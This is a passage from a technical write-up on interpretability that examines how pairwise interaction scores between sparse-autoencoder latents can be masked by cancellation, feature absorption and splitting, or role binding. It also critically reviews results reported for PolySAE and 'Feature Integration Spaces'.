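That residual also limits how large an interaction cancellation can hide. Under uniform sampling, the pair coefficients of Ma and colleagues reflect only the average mixed difference, so any variation around that average belongs to larger groups of latents and contributes to SAR₂. The standard deviation of a pair's mixed difference is therefore at most 4√SAR₂ times that of the output. In their removal experiments, interactions among three or more latents accounted for an estimated 0.4% of the variance, which gives a limit of about 0.25 output standard deviations. Cancellation could still hide an interaction several times larger than the typical pair score of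 about 0.07, but only if most of that 0.4% came from groups containing the pair.

Averaging over prompts can cancel interactions in the same way, for example when a pair raises the readout on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest. A histogram of the pair's scores on individual prompts would show two peaks.

Zero interaction is also different from statistical independence. The effects of two latents can add even if the latents are always active together, and a pair that is rarely active together can interact strongly when it is. An interaction that is zero on every background may still be nonzero for a different readout or scale.

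### Pairs that come from the dictionary

A pair score describes the model in terms of one dictionary's latents, and another dictionary can divide the same activation differently. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies two ways this happens. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive on some inputs where it should be active, because a more specific latent has taken over its direction.

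Chanin and colleagues' main example comes from an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent is active on most tokens that start with "S", but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active there instead, and its decoder direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they took the "starts with S" direction out of that latent, removing what was left had no significant effect.

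Training for sparsity encourages absorption. Every "short" token starts with "S", so a dictionary with separate latents for the two features has to use both on each such token. If the "short" latent includes both directions, it can reconstruct the token equally well on its own. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data where one feature occurs only when another does, and found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

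Absorption can hide an interaction when we compute pairwise scores. Suppose an activation contains one unit of a general concept p and one unit of a specific concept c, and a later neuron computes ReLU(p + c − 1), the AND neuron from earlier. All three dictionaries below reconstruct this activation perfectly.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Single scores (Shapley) | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
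| Separate latents | One for p and one for c | ½ and ½ | +1 |
| Absorption | One for p + c | 1 | None |
| Near-duplicates | Two, each contributing ½(p + c) | ½ and ½ | +1 |

With absorption, the whole interaction becomes the single effect of one latent. Adding the inactive latent for p as a player doesn't help, since removing it changes nothing. The near-duplicates have exactly the same scores as the separate latents, but their interaction is not between two concepts. They interact because the neuron responds non-linearly to the amount of one direction, and the dictionary has divided that amount between two latents. If the neuron reached its maximum at half that amount, the duplicates would look like backups. The mixtures of latents tested by Ma and colleagues probably interact more for a similar reason.

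Splitting can also make an interaction harder to find. In an SAE for layer 0 of the same model, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Suppose a smaller dictionary has one latent for both, and that latent scores 0.4 with some partner on each of 100 prompts. If 60 of the prompts contain the lowercase letter and 40 the uppercase one, the two latents in the larger dictionary have average scores of 0.24 and 0.16 across all 100 prompts. Both pairs then rank lower than the original pair, even though the model hasn't changed.

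A slight change in context can also change which latents are active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", adding up to five adjectives to each noun. With the adjectives added, some of the latents originally active on the noun's token became inactive, so latents do not simply accumulate. Some SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active, so in those a new latent must displace an old one. Part of the change may also reflect a real difference in how the model represents the noun. In both cases, a pair that has a score on one prompt may be missing on a nearly identical one.

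Pair scores also depend on how the crosscoder was trained. Two crosscoders for the same model can give different pair scores if only one was trained with the penalty from *Interactions between crosscoder features*.

Three checks help to separate the model's interactions from the dictionary's:

- Compare the pair's decoder directions. If they are nearly parallel, merge the two latents into one player and check whether its scores with other latents still make sense.
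- Repeat the measurement with a dictionary of another size or from another training run, and look for an interaction between the same concepts rather than the same latent numbers.
- If a linear classifier finds a concept in the activation but its latent is inactive, look for a latent that has absorbed it. Dividing that latent's contribution into a part along the classifier's direction and a remainder turns the hidden interaction into a pair that the experimenter can score.

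The experimenter should choose the direction for the last check in advance, because almost any latent can be split into two parts that interact.

### Who loves whom

An interaction also differs from a relation, so interaction scores can miss which role each feature plays. "Alice loves Bob" and "Bob loves Alice" contain the same words but assign the roles differently. Suppose an SAE at the last token has latents for "Alice", "Bob" and "love", and each has the same activation in both sentences. Each coalition then adds the same vectors to the activation. If the fixed remainder and all other inputs to the later layers are also the same, v(S) is identical for every coalition. Every index then gives both sentences the same scores, even for triples, because all the scores are computed from the same outputs.

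A model that correctly answers "Who loves whom?" must represent the difference between the two sentences somewhere. The difference could be in other latents, the reconstruction error or the activations of earlier tokens. If it is in the fixed part of the game, the pair scores may change from one sentence to the other even though none of the players represents the roles.

The scores also have no direction, because swapping i and j leaves the mixed difference unchanged. In a given sentence, the score for Alice and Bob equals the score for Bob and Alice. If the score changed from +0.8 in one sentence to −0.8 in the other, we could tell that word order matters, but not who loves whom.

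One solution is to make latents at separate token positions the players. Suppose the readout is the logit for "Alice" minus the logit for "Bob" after "The one who loves is", and the model copies the name before "loves" only when the latent for "loves" is present. With an effect of 2, the pair scores are:

| Sentence | Name before the verb, with "loves" | Name after the verb, with "loves" |
|---|---|---|
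| Alice loves Bob | Alice: +2 | Bob: 0 |
| Bob loves Alice | Bob: −2 | Alice: 0 |

The scores now identify which occurrence of a name interacts with the verb. This matters most when one name fills both roles, as Bob does in "Alice loves Bob, but Bob loves Carol", because merging his two occurrences would mix up the roles. However, a name's position doesn't determine its role. In "Bob is loved by Alice", Alice is the lover but comes last. The scores can still pick her out, but only because the readout is for the person who loves. With a readout for the person who is loved, the same method would pick out Bob.

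Treating each position separately also increases the number of players. With 16 latents at each of three tokens, there are 48 players and 1,128 pairs, instead of 16 players and 120 pairs. The layer has to be early enough that attention hasn't already combined the words at a later token.

Another solution uses the ordered query-key terms of Kamath and colleagues, in which "Alice" at the query and "Bob" at the key is a different term from the reverse. These terms show which token attends to which information in a given head. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, for example, a query latent for first names at "Sally" matches a key latent for titles at "Aunt", and the head marks "Sally" as an aunt's name, which comes close to assigning a role to a person.

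But the order of query and key only indicates which token attends to which. In a left-to-right model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "Bob" can attend to "Alice" in the first sentence, and "Alice" to "Bob" in the second, whatever the verb is. To work out who loves whom, the experimenter also has to find out what the head copies and how later layers use it.

The dictionary might also contain latents for names in specific roles. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained an SAE on 2,000 prompts from the names task. For each of 16 names, it found at least one latent whose average activation differed by 28 units or more depending on whether the name was the indirect object or the subject. With such latents, the two sentences about Alice and Bob would have different players. Those prompts cover only one narrow task, though, and a general dictionary would need a separate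 latent for every combination of name and role. The differences in activation also don't show that the model uses these latents to track roles.

Models may instead represent roles separately from names. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models encode entity and relation indices in a small linear subspace of the activation. Latents for these indices could carry role information, but the original problem can return if they are all active at the same token. The set "Alice", "Bob", "lover" and "loved" is the same for both sentences and does not specify which name has which role.

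### Interactions in the encoding

Latents can also combine in the activation itself, which is what the product terms in *PolySAE* describe. The dictionary keeps the usual SAE encoder, and its decoder includes products of two and three latents:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z ⊗ z lists the products of all pairs of latent activations, and λ₂ and λ₃ control how strongly the products contribute. Setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE. A separate vector for every pair of latents would take too many parameters, so PolySAE projects z onto a small number of shared dimensions, typically about 64. It squares the result in each dimension r and maps the squares back to the activation. The square contains all the pairs:

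(Σᵢ zᵢUᵢᵣ)² = Σᵢ zᵢ²Uᵢᵣ² + 2 Σ_{i<j} zᵢzⱼUᵢᵣUⱼᵣ

For GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% to the number of parameters.

The paper compares ordinary SAEs and PolySAEs on four language models, with three versions of each SAE. It measures how well the single most informative latent classifies texts, for instance by language or topic. Performance is scored with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. PolySAE raised the average F1 by about 8 percentage points, with the largest gain in GPT-2 small (11.7) and the smallest in Gemma-2-2B (3.3). When the classifier could use five latents, the average advantage fell to about 5.5 points, and for one version in Gemma the ordinary SAE was 7 points better. Part of the single-latent gain therefore comes from PolySAE putting information into one latent that an ordinary SAE spreads over several.

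The products did not generally improve reconstruction. PolySAE's error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. PolySAE seems to have learned different latents, but there is little evidence that activations contain product structure that a sum of latents can't reconstruct.

In GPT-2 small, the strength of a pair's product term had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two latents were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE activations. This shows that the product weights don't simply reflect co-occurrence, but the comparison is uneven. Covariance is calculated from the activations, so it depends directly on co-occurrence, while the strength of a product term comes from the decoder weights alone. A pair that is never active together can have a large weight that never affects a reconstruction,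 so random weights could also have a correlation near zero. As a more direct test, GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs on how well their product matched a combined concept. About 12% scored above 0.9, so only a minority of pairs were clear combinations.

What the experimenter removes determines whether these combinations count as interactions in the output. Suppose the activation for "Starbucks" contains a coffee direction, a star direction and a brand direction q, and the readout depends only on q.

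| Dictionary | What happens when "coffee" is removed | Single effects | Pair score of "coffee" and "star" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE with a "Starbucks" latent | q stays | "Starbucks": 1 | 0 |
| PolySAE with a "coffee" × "star" product | q disappears too | "Coffee" and "star" alone: 0 | +1 |

The later layers are the same in both cases, and the readout can even be linear. The pair score of +1 comes entirely from the decoder's product. If the readout didn't depend on q, the product would still be in the activation but the pair score would be zero.

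The paper's steering experiment doesn't test these products either. It adds the ordinary decoder directions of two latents, such as those for "Canada" and "oil", to GPT-2's activations and checks whether a related word such as "Keystone" becomes more likely. The target word rose in the ranking for 230 of 324 combinations of prompt and concept. One would also have to add each direction separately and compare the effects on the target's logit to find out whether the two directions interact.

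*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes a broader hypothesis, called dual encoding, that the same activations store both which concepts are present and how they combine. Claflin trained an SAE on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, and then a second model that predicts the SAE's reconstruction error from linear terms and products of pairs of latents. The second model reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of the correction came from the linear terms. A larger or better-trained SAE might have captured the linear part without any products.

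Training both parts together reduced the error by 41% relative to a comparison SAE, from 0.275 to 0.162. But Claflin reports an error of 0.136 for the SAE from the first stage, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. The linear terms alone reduced the divergence from the original model's output by 50.9%, and adding the products increased that reduction only slightly, to 51.9%.

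The behavioral evidence comes from one unit, chosen from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion. Changing its activation affected formal and informal words differently depending on how emotional they were (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence for a general theory. The interaction is also between two properties of the output words, not between two latents. A direct test would change the formality latent and the emotion latent separately and together, and compute the mixed difference for each group of words.
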